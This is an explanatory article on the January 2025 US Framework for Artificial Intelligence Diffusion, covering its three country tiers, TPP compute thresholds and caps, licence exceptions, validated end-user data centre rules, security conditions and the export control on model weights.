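# The January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion and its three-tier country system

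## Why the rule was written and what it set out to control

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was a US export regulation covering advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send these items anywhere, then eased that requirement depending on the country, the quantity and the security of the site. Commentators divide the countries into three tiers: the United States and 18 allies in tier 1, most other countries in tier 2, and arms-embargoed countries plus Macau in tier 3. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, when a new regulation restored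 earlier licence requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Dates and legal form

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544). It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect when the agency issues it, while the agency still collects public comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first.

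The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the last day for comments. Data centres had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions on protecting buildings and networks and vetting staff. Companies that could move quickly could use some of the new exceptions and authorisations at once, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS justified the delay by the breadth of the rule, which put new worldwide requirements on a fast-developing industry. The delay also meant that a new administration would be in office before anyone had to comply.

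### How US export licensing works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry lists a code number, the reasons for the control and the destinations where it applies. A seller looks up the item, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews sensitive applications with other departments such as State, Defense and Energy. A company must do the same if it re-exports the item from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to someone else within a country.

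The regulations also state how BIS is likely to decide an application. Under a "presumption of approval", the applicant can expect a licence unless something is wrong. A "presumption of denial" reverses that, and a "policy of denial" is stricter still. A license exception lets a seller export without applying for a licence, provided the seller and buyer meet stated conditions. Much of the 2025 rule consisted of a very broad licence requirement followed by such exceptions.

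BIS also required applicants for AI chip licences to attach a purchase order or a firm contract. It planned to use the purchase orders to track how much computing power it had licensed to each country. The licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, so a law confined to goods shipped from the United States would miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is a product of such technology. For advanced chips, this test had previously applied only to certain destinations and companies. The January 2025 rule applied it worldwide, so a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Brazil fell under US licensing even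 if it never entered the United States.

### Measuring computing power

BIS needed a unit that would work across chip models, and it used one from its earlier controls, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists largely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values, and if it has several processing units, their TPP values are added together.

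Nvidia rates its H100 data centre chip, which became the common yardstick for AI computing, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which have half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip zeros, but BIS's technical notes require the ordinary "dense" figure.

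The worldwide licence requirement covered data centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's. It also covered those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of silicon, was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small, dense chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were not covered below a TPP of 4,800, and above it they could still be exported to most of the world under a licence exception.

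Because TPP adds up across chips, BIS could set a single limit for a whole country. The cap for most tier 2 countries, 790 million TPP, comes to 50,000 H100-equivalents. TPP is a crude measure because it counts peak arithmetic performance but not memory or the connections between chips, which large training runs also depend on. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory separately and describes it as critical to AI training.

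### The controls of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It wanted to slow China's military modernisation and weapons design, and to limit mass surveillance. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and extended the chip controls to more countries of concern. It also covered companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated, so that a Chinese cloud company could not buy chips through an office elsewhere. In October 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User programme to data centres so that it could approve an operator once instead of licensing each shipment. In December it added new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment.

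The 2023 expansion of export controls to countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia contributed most to the diffusion rule. Both countries wanted large numbers of American chips and had close ties with China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), US officials feared that Chinese institutions would rent chips through overseas cloud services, or use shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import chips freely. The officials granted some licences to the Emirates, but only after months of negotiation. G42, an Emirati technology company, had to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and partner with Microsoft before it received its Nvidia chips.

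Officials liked the terms of that deal but not how long it took. Repeating it country by country looked unworkable, so they wanted a standard system that would secure similar commitments in bulk. Given this history, the rule seems less purely restrictive than its worldwide scope suggests. It offered a quicker and more predictable route to buyers in Gulf states who already needed a licence, while buyers in countries such as Brazil faced the requirement for the first time.

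### BIS's reasoning

BIS's rule controlled the weights of only the most advanced closed-weight AI models, those whose developers had not published the weights. Weights are the millions or billions of numbers inside a model that an algorithm adjusts during training, using large amounts of data, until the model's output improves. Designers write the model's structure, or architecture, in code, but its output is meaningless until the model is trained. BIS argued that outsiders can often read about an architecture or reverse-engineer it but cannot guess the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can more easily remove its safeguards against dangerous uses.

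Training the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS pointed out that leading developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade, and planned far larger clusters by 2030. It therefore treated the amount of computation used in training as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. The evidence supports this for a given architecture, a qualification that BIS included. Better methods also get more out of the same chips, and BIS credited private algorithmic advances with part of the lead of closed models. A limit on chips can therefore slow a developer, but it does not set a maximum on what the developer can achieve.

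BIS feared that future models would make it easier for malicious users to develop chemical or biological weapons, conduct cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. It relied on assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Most of these harms had not yet occurred, but BIS judged that the next generation of models would significantly lower the barriers to them, and it wanted controls in place before those models spread.

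The concern with chips is diversion, in which a legally exported item passes to a country, user or use for which it was not authorised. BIS cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. These reports showed how chips could be diverted, but BIS did not estimate how many had been obtained this way, and the case for a licence requirement covering every country depends partly on that number. The argument for controlling model weights needs less evidence, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and one theft may be enough to make them permanently available. BIS held that some risk remained even with an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls.

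BIS gave two reasons against keeping all chips and models in the United States. American developers might need large computing clusters abroad, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. Foreign companies and researchers would also find beneficial uses that American firms would miss, but only if they had access to chips or models. The 2018 Act also supports allowing some exports, since it treats US technological leadership as a matter of national security and directs BIS to focus controls on core technologies.

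The solution was to control where the computing clusters and model weights were located. BIS would steer the largest clusters to places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse, and allow the most advanced American weights to leave the country only under strict security. The rule put no new restrictions on using models remotely, through applications or through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software call on another's model. A hospital in Nairobi could go on using the best American model over the internet, although a Kenyan company would need a licence to hold a copy of its weights. However, buyers in allied countries who used the main exception for chips had to promise not to rent clusters for training frontier models to companies from outside the allied group without BIS's permission.

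BIS also wanted the largest clusters and newest model weights to spread in stages, so that governments and developers would have time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before it reached the rest of the world. It therefore set the limits for approved tier 2 operators about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected frontier training to need. It argued that most trade in chips and models would continue largely unimpeded, and estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions to its paperwork. That figure is a poor measure of the wider economic cost because it excludes sales that companies would lose and data centres they would build elsewhere.

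Officials described the purpose in more openly national terms when they announced the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". In a fact sheet the same day, the White House called it essential not to "offshore" the technology and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". These aims overlap with the security argument, but a wish to keep frontier training at home justifies limits even on a very secure data centre in a tier 2 country. If diversion were the only worry, such a data centre should be as acceptable as one in an allied country.

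### A different aim from the China controls

With the controls of 2022 and 2023, BIS tried to deny any advanced chips to military and intelligence services in countries such as China, because it had concluded that they could put even small numbers to harmful use. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the January 2025 rule as a change from a simple line around China and a few other countries to a sweeping framework for where chips could go and under what conditions.

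The 2025 rule kept the strict treatment of arms-embargoed countries and added controls based on scale everywhere else. BIS objected to an uncontrolled build-up of enough chips to train a frontier model, even where the buyer had no known link to China and had broken no law. It provided an exception for small orders, such as a university in a tier 2 country buying a few hundred chips. Companies and governments that had never been targets of US chip controls now had to account for how much computing power they held, and where.

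## The three groups of countries and their limits on computing power

### Who was in each group

Twelve of the 18 allies in tier 1 were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology. Each country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

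Both criteria are loose, and the rule contains no assessment of any country against them. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were left off the list, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. CSIS inferred that the US government wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, and that even a dependable ally could therefore fail to qualify if its customs and licensing offices were weak.

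Tier 3 consisted of Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Tier 2 contained the remaining countries, roughly 150 of them. It was the default and required no finding against a country, so India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen.

BIS considered where the chips were going and where the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, had their headquarters. BIS already applied this headquarters test to tier 3 companies, and the 2025 rule extended it to all three groups. A Singaporean company's data centre in Frankfurt could not use the exception available to a German company's data centre there. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. Volvo would count as Chinese,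 and BIS would by default deny it a licence even for chips delivered in Sweden.

### The exceptions

Every order for controlled data centre chips began with the worldwide licence requirement. The seller then checked whether a license exception applied.

For a tier 1 buyer in a tier 1 country, the exception was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which had no limit on quantity. The seller had to obtain a one-time certificate from the company that would own the chips, and tell that company in writing with each shipment that the chips came under AIA. In the certificate, the owner promised not to provide the chips to prohibited users or for prohibited uses, and not to transfer them to anyone based outside tier 1 without BIS's permission. It also promised not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model, meaning a closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more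 operations. An Irish cloud company could still rent chips to an Indian bank to run a chatbot or train a small model. BIS asked for the certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception covered small orders. Any customer outside tier 3 and without a tier 3 parent could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. These chips did not count against any national limit. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

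The Low Processing Performance (LPP) licence exception appeared to relax controls for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where buyers had needed a licence for even one controlled chip since 2023. But a separate clause in the rule omitted LPP from the exceptions that sellers could use for countries already under chip controls. This looks like a drafting error, since LPP's own terms excluded only tier 3.

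The third exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), protected supply chains. A private company outside tier 3 could receive chips to develop, make or store products containing them, for example at a server factory in Mexico. It could not use the chips to train AI models, and the finished products had to go to customers outside tier 3. Companies controlled by a foreign government could not use ACM. Shipments did not count against national limits, but exporters had to keep a record of the chips entering and leaving each factory or warehouse and update it at least every six months.

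### The country allocation

A tier 2 buyer that wanted more than LPP allowed could seek approval as a Validated End User (VEU), which came with separate and larger limits, or apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval until the chips licensed to the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, and with a policy of denial after that.

Each country's allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would get nothing more until 2028. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count. Chips stopped counting if they failed or if the owner lost, moved or resold them. In practice, the allocation was first come, first served, and BIS planned to publish running totals. CSIS expected governments to reserve their allocations for national projects, and expected some neighbouring countries to pool theirs.

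BIS began counting shipments on 13 January 2025, four months before anyone had to comply. Patel and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear how BIS would learn of shipments made during those four months.

A country's allocation could as much as double, to 1.58 billion TPP, if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House described agreements covering export controls, technology security and clean energy. A company applying for a licence above the cap could name the officials in its host government whom BIS should approach. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries with a higher allocation was empty.

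Every tier 2 country had the same default cap, so Malta could license as many chips as India. This spared BIS 150 separate negotiations, but the cap was unrelated to a country's population, its economy or the risk of diversion there.

### What the limits would buy

Nvidia's later chips have a much higher TPP than the H100, so a limit fixed in TPP covers fewer of them. CSIS converted the limits into numbers of chips using data from SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm where Patel and colleagues work. The table uses the same method, with about 36,000 TPP for a B200 and 60,000 for each processor in a GB300 system, which Nvidia introduced in 2025.

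| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Doubled allocation | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,300 |

CSIS also estimated that, if hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, the country allocation would cover only about 6,400 chips of the kind on sale in 2027.

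The cap allows fewer chips as they become more powerful, but 13,200 GB300 processors have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s. A country at its cap would therefore have kept the same peak computing power while everyone else's grew. Switching to GB300s would still have meant some real loss, because their TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, which developers also use for training, a GB300 is hardly faster than a B200 but uses two-thirds more of the allocation.

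BIS said the small-order limit was well below what a frontier model needed, and a rough calculation supports this. At 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is nearly five years on the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order limit. A tier 2 country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 chips in one cluster could have finished the run in about two months and reached the threshold for a controlled model. It would then have fallen behind as developers elsewhere built larger clusters. Elon Musk's xAI had already announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s, twice that allocation.

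CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. That is a large sum for a university or a ministry but an ordinary one for a cloud company. Patel and colleagues warned that a single company's cluster of 13,000 GB300 processors could use up a country's cap.

### An example with three buyers

Suppose that a university, a local cloud company and an American cloud company all want H100s in the same tier 2 country.

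The university orders 400 chips, totalling 6.3 million TPP. The order qualifies for the LPP exception, so it needs no licence and uses none of the country's allocation. The university must buy directly from an exporter, because LPP does not cover sales through distributors or transfers within the country. It certifies that it has not used up its limit for the year, and the exporter notifies BIS before shipping.

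The local cloud company wants 20,000 chips, or 317 million TPP, and has no VEU approval, so it applies for a licence with a purchase order attached. If BIS approves, the order uses 40 percent of the country's allocation.

The American company plans a data centre with 40,000 H100s, or 633 million TPP. If it is approved as a Universal VEU, it needs no licence and the chips do not count against the country's allocation, though they do count towards the limits on how much of its own computing power the company may place abroad. Without that approval, it too must apply for a licence. The two orders would then total 950 million TPP, more than the allocation. If the American company applies first, the local one can get only about 9,900 of the 20,000 chips it wanted. If the government gave an assurance that doubled the allocation, both orders would fit.

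The rule was unclear about an American company in this position. One paragraph gave applicants with headquarters in tier 1 a presumption of approval, and the next applied the country allocation to any tier 2 destination. On the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued that licensed shipments by a company such as Amazon would count towards the cap like anyone else's. BIS's plan to add up all chips licensed to each destination supports his view, but does not settle whether BIS would have refused the American company a licence once the cap was reached.

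If the data centre's owner were Chinese, BIS would presume to deny the licence however much of the allocation remained.

### Which countries the caps would have constrained

CSIS concluded that Malaysia would be hit hardest. SemiAnalysis projected that Malaysian data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it built for Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. A rack of 72 GB300 processors draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the 13,200 processors allowed under Malaysia's allocation would have needed only about 24 megawatts. Nearly all of the planned AI capacity, about 1.7 gigawatts, would therefore have depended on approved operators.

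American companies could have taken over some of it, but those with Universal VEU status could place no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one tier 2 country. CSIS thought that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed that share, and Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's plans there would put it right at the limit. Much of the remaining demand was Chinese. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. Disrupting these plans served the aims of officials who worried about Chinese access to chips abroad.

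CSIS ranked India second. It had about 3 gigawatts planned, but American cloud companies backed more projects there than in Malaysia, which gave it some protection. The most exposed project was a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat that the Indian conglomerate Reliance had announced. In Brazil the rule threatened a proposed 4.75-gigawatt "AI City", and CSIS expected Indonesia to suffer too. The Gulf states had ambitious long-term plans but relatively little confirmed capacity through 2027, and CSIS expected them to benefit from the clearer procedure.

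These figures describe planned capacity, not all of which will be built. They also overstate the caps' effect on global chip sales. Patel and colleagues put AI-driven capacity in tier 2 countries at more than 5 gigawatts by 2027, but considered only some of it at risk. They expected much of the displaced demand to move to tier 1 countries or to American operators. CSIS named Australia, with about 3 gigawatts planned, as the most likely beneficiary among the allies. BIS never enforced the caps, so these forecasts can't be checked against actual results.

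For most tier 2 countries, the cap was far above any likely demand. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the rule mainly affected the few countries able to build major AI data centres. CSIS accepted that few tier 2 countries were serious contenders, but thought this overlooked the political damage of forbidding a country to try, which is very different from telling it that it will probably not succeed. Both seem right. The caps would have affected few projects in the short term, but they gave many governments a reason to worry about depending on American chips.

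### Small orders and shell companies

Patel and colleagues called the LPP exception "the loophole". Smugglers may already buy in small quantities, and each new shell company would have its own limit of 1,700 H100s a year. Thirty such companies in one country could import about 51,000 a year, more than the country's three-year allocation, and none of those chips would count against that allocation. Gadget Review's *AI Chip Security Gap* reported that the AI developer Anthropic raised the same concern in April 2025 and valued one customer's allowance at about $40 million.

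There is good evidence that Chinese buyers can use this method. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites the case of chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that ended up with Huawei. The case showed how Chinese firms could use shell companies and intermediary design firms to evade controls.

BIS had anticipated some of this. It applied the limit to each ultimate parent, so a group with ten subsidiaries shared one allowance. The buyer had to certify that it had not reached the limit and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping, and to notify it in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. A buyer that reached its annual limit also had to report that. Excluding distributors removed one layer of middlemen between the exporter and the owner.

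All of these duties relied on honest declarations. A limit per parent company does little if a shell company can hide who the parent is. BIS could receive the certificate for a smaller shipment a month after the chips had left, and the exception did not require the buyer to report their location afterwards.

For most of the world, however, LPP was stricter than the previous rules. Buyers in Malaysia and Thailand, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as smuggling hotspots, had needed no licence for chips in any quantity. The new paperwork would have given BIS a list of buyers, which an analyst could check for suspicious patterns, for example thirty new companies sharing an address. Licensing every small order would have closed the gap more firmly, but it would have meant long delays for universities and more work for a small agency. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended keeping small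 purchases easy while maintaining caps on countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A lower threshold would have been a reasonable compromise, since 1,700 H100s is far more than most university departments need.

### Checking where exported chips are

The caps and exceptions could work only if chips stayed where their owners said they were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews the checks that governments and companies could put in place within about a year. BIS can already compare licences, invoices and shipping records, but smugglers can forge documents, and chips become hard to trace once a foreign reseller owns them. BIS also lacks a general inventory to check the records against. Approved data centre operators had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but ordinary buyers did not.

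Physical inspections are more reliable, but they are slow and expensive, and they can still fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers stood in for machines already sent to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run. They also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country.

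The most promising new method for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, counting both directions, can be no more than about 500 kilometres away, which would rule out China. The chip signs its answer with a unique cryptographic key, so another device cannot easily reply in its place. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers, far less than the chips are worth.

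The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An owner can delay the answers to hide a chip's location, and someone who takes over one of the servers can falsify the measurements. Nvidia's software is optional, but a bill called the Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

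Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. As Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk, a customer can log in to a data centre from anywhere, so a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia that never leave the building. Auditors could check how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer, but they would need access to the provider's records, and export enforcement does not yet include such audits.

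## Approved data centre operators, security conditions and model weights

BIS most closely supervised the data centre operators that it approved in advance. These operators had to open their records and sites to BIS and meet many security conditions. In return, they could import many more chips than the country allocation allowed. The 2025 rule split the validated end-user (VEU) programme of October 2024 into a Universal VEU and a National VEU.

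### One approval for many countries

A company could apply for Universal VEU status if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a tier 1 country. One approval let it build data centres anywhere outside tier 3, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. The owner of the chips applied, and any separate operator needed its own approval.

AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the procedure in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, and could not add conditions to the original approval beyond those it had published. An approved company had to give 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new data centre, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could then require a licence or set extra conditions for entering a new country, so the approval did not give a company unrestricted permission to expand into other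 countries.

A company could place at most 25 percent of its computing power outside tier 1, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company's total included chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries, but not chips it rented from others.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the number of H100-equivalents delivered worldwide at roughly 15 million. An American cloud company that owns one million of them must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may place up to 250,000 in tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to use the full amount. Those 70,000 chips come to 1.1 billion TPP, about 40 percent more than a whole country's default allocation. If the company is already at its limit in Malaysia and wants another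 7,000 chips there, it must add 93,000 outside Malaysia to keep the country's share at 7 percent.

These percentages favoured the largest companies. A tier 1 company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could place only 7,000 in a given tier 2 country. It could place more as a National VEU, a status also open to tier 1 companies. The National VEU limit would have reached 320,000 H100s per country by 2027, and only a company with more than 4.5 million H100-equivalents could have placed more than that in one country as a Universal VEU.

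### Approval by company and country

Any company could apply for National VEU status unless it or its parent was based in tier 3. Companies needed a separate approval for each country. BIS set no target time for deciding applications and could add conditions according to the risks in the country. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

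The regulations are inconsistent about the host government's role. Under one passage, BIS "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company. Under another, a company from a tier 2 country is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States. If the second passage governed, BIS could not have approved an Indonesian company until Indonesia had such an arrangement, however good the company's security was.

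The framework limited each company's total computing power in a country, and the limit rose every quarter until 2027. Several companies could hold approvals in the same country, and their chips did not count against the country allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need, so its forecast for the largest cluster in any quarter should equal the limit one year later. The table compares that implied forecast with the largest AI data centre that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified by the end of each quarter.

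| Period | Limit, million TPP | Limit in H100s | Implied forecast of largest cluster, in H100s | Largest actual site, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 170,000 | 300,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 220,000 | 300,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 270,000 | 470,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 320,000 | 690,000 |
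| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 320,000 | 760,000 (late May) |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 320,000 | – |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 320,000 | – |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | – | – |

BIS underestimated the size of the largest sites, which were 1.4 to 1.8 times the implied forecast in 2025 and more than twice the forecast by March 2026. The error was much smaller when measured in time, because the size of the largest site doubled about every seven months. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, each limit took effect 10 to 14 months after the largest site had passed that size, so the 12-month gap roughly held for most of the period.

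The gap would have widened in 2027, when the limit stopped rising at 320,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site had passed that size in October 2025, so an operator at its limit would have been about 15 months behind at the start of 2027 and 26 months behind at the end.

The comparison is approximate, partly because Epoch AI's conversion into H100-equivalents may not match BIS's TPP formula for newer chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also notes that a whole site is not necessarily devoted to one training run. BIS's limit covered all of a company's sites in a country, so it was tighter than a comparison with single sites suggests.

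Some projects in tier 2 countries exceeded the schedule's limit for one company, or were projected to. Epoch AI estimated that a site run by the data centre company DayOne in Johor, Malaysia, held 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the limit was 120,000. Several chip owners with separate approvals could still have shared such a site. In the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI projected that the Stargate campus owned by G42 would reach 250,000 in December 2026, just within the limit, and 2 million by January 2028, which the schedule would not have allowed.

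### The security conditions

The conditions for both kinds of approval are in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. They cover the building, the owner's business ties and how the owner uses its chips.

Each data centre had to apply the cybersecurity controls in NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue, at the level of FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services holding unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The operator also had to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on AI security and keep logs of how customers used its systems.

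Weights of controlled models needed more protection. The operator had to store them on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, the cut-off is about 63 kilobytes per second, or very roughly 16,000 word fragments per second, which a popular chatbot can easily exceed.

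The physical security conditions prohibited windows in server rooms and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to detect and defeat tampering, and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. A private company could do little if the host government seized them, which may be one reason BIS also wanted agreements between governments.

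**Personnel.** The operator had to vet everyone with access to the site or its systems and run an insider-threat programme. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for a company on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties. Former Huawei engineers could therefore not have unescorted access, and former ByteDance engineers would have needed extra vetting.

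An approved operator had to stop depending on tier 3 companies for advanced chips and networking equipment. It could have no ties, including joint research, to foreign military and intelligence bodies restricted by US export rules. It had to disclose joint ventures with tier 3 companies and nearly all investment from them. Even a non-American operator had to follow US outbound investment rules, which restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. Much of this resembles the terms US officials had negotiated with G42. The operator was also responsible for chips in transit and had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.

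Operators had to report twice a year on their chips at every site, including any chips they had lost, moved or resold. A National VEU also had to list its current customers. BIS could inspect records and sites, and could revoke an approval in one country or everywhere. The deadlines were confusing because the supplement required reports on 1 February and 1 August, while the main regulation required similar ones on 15 January and 15 July.

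No approved operator could train a controlled model outside tier 1 without BIS's permission, or rent out computing power for such training to a company based outside tier 1. An operator could fine-tune an existing controlled model using up to 25 percent of the operations in the original training, sell API access, and rent out chips for inference (running a trained model). An Indian operator with 320,000 H100s would have had enough chips to train a frontier model but would still have needed permission. The 12-month gap was a second safeguard in case an operator broke its promise.

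### What approval was worth

By 2027 a single National VEU could have held more than six times its country's entire default allocation, and it could have planned a large data centre without waiting for a BIS licensing decision on each order. A company whose VEU application failed could still have applied for ordinary licences.

The cost of compliance for data centres is harder to judge, because BIS published no estimate. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) described the requirements as extensive. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the rule "arguably the most complex" set of export controls that BIS had ever issued. The burden would have been uneven, because the largest American cloud companies already ran FedRAMP High services for the US government, while a regional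 operator in Brazil or Malaysia would probably have needed new systems and assessors, and perhaps new networking equipment.

The 180-day notice for new sites looks long in an industry whose largest site doubled in size every seven months. A company constructing its own building could give notice during the work and lose little time, but one leasing finished space would have lost up to half a year. For National VEUs, the talks between governments were the more serious risk because nobody could predict how long they would take.

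### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, under control list entry ECCN 4E091, which BIS has since removed. The control applied to closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models in early 2025, so the control would not have affected any existing model.

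BIS explained that training a simple model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (learned values, such as weights) and D is the number of pieces of training data. For each piece of data, the model performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For example, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion word fragments takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26.

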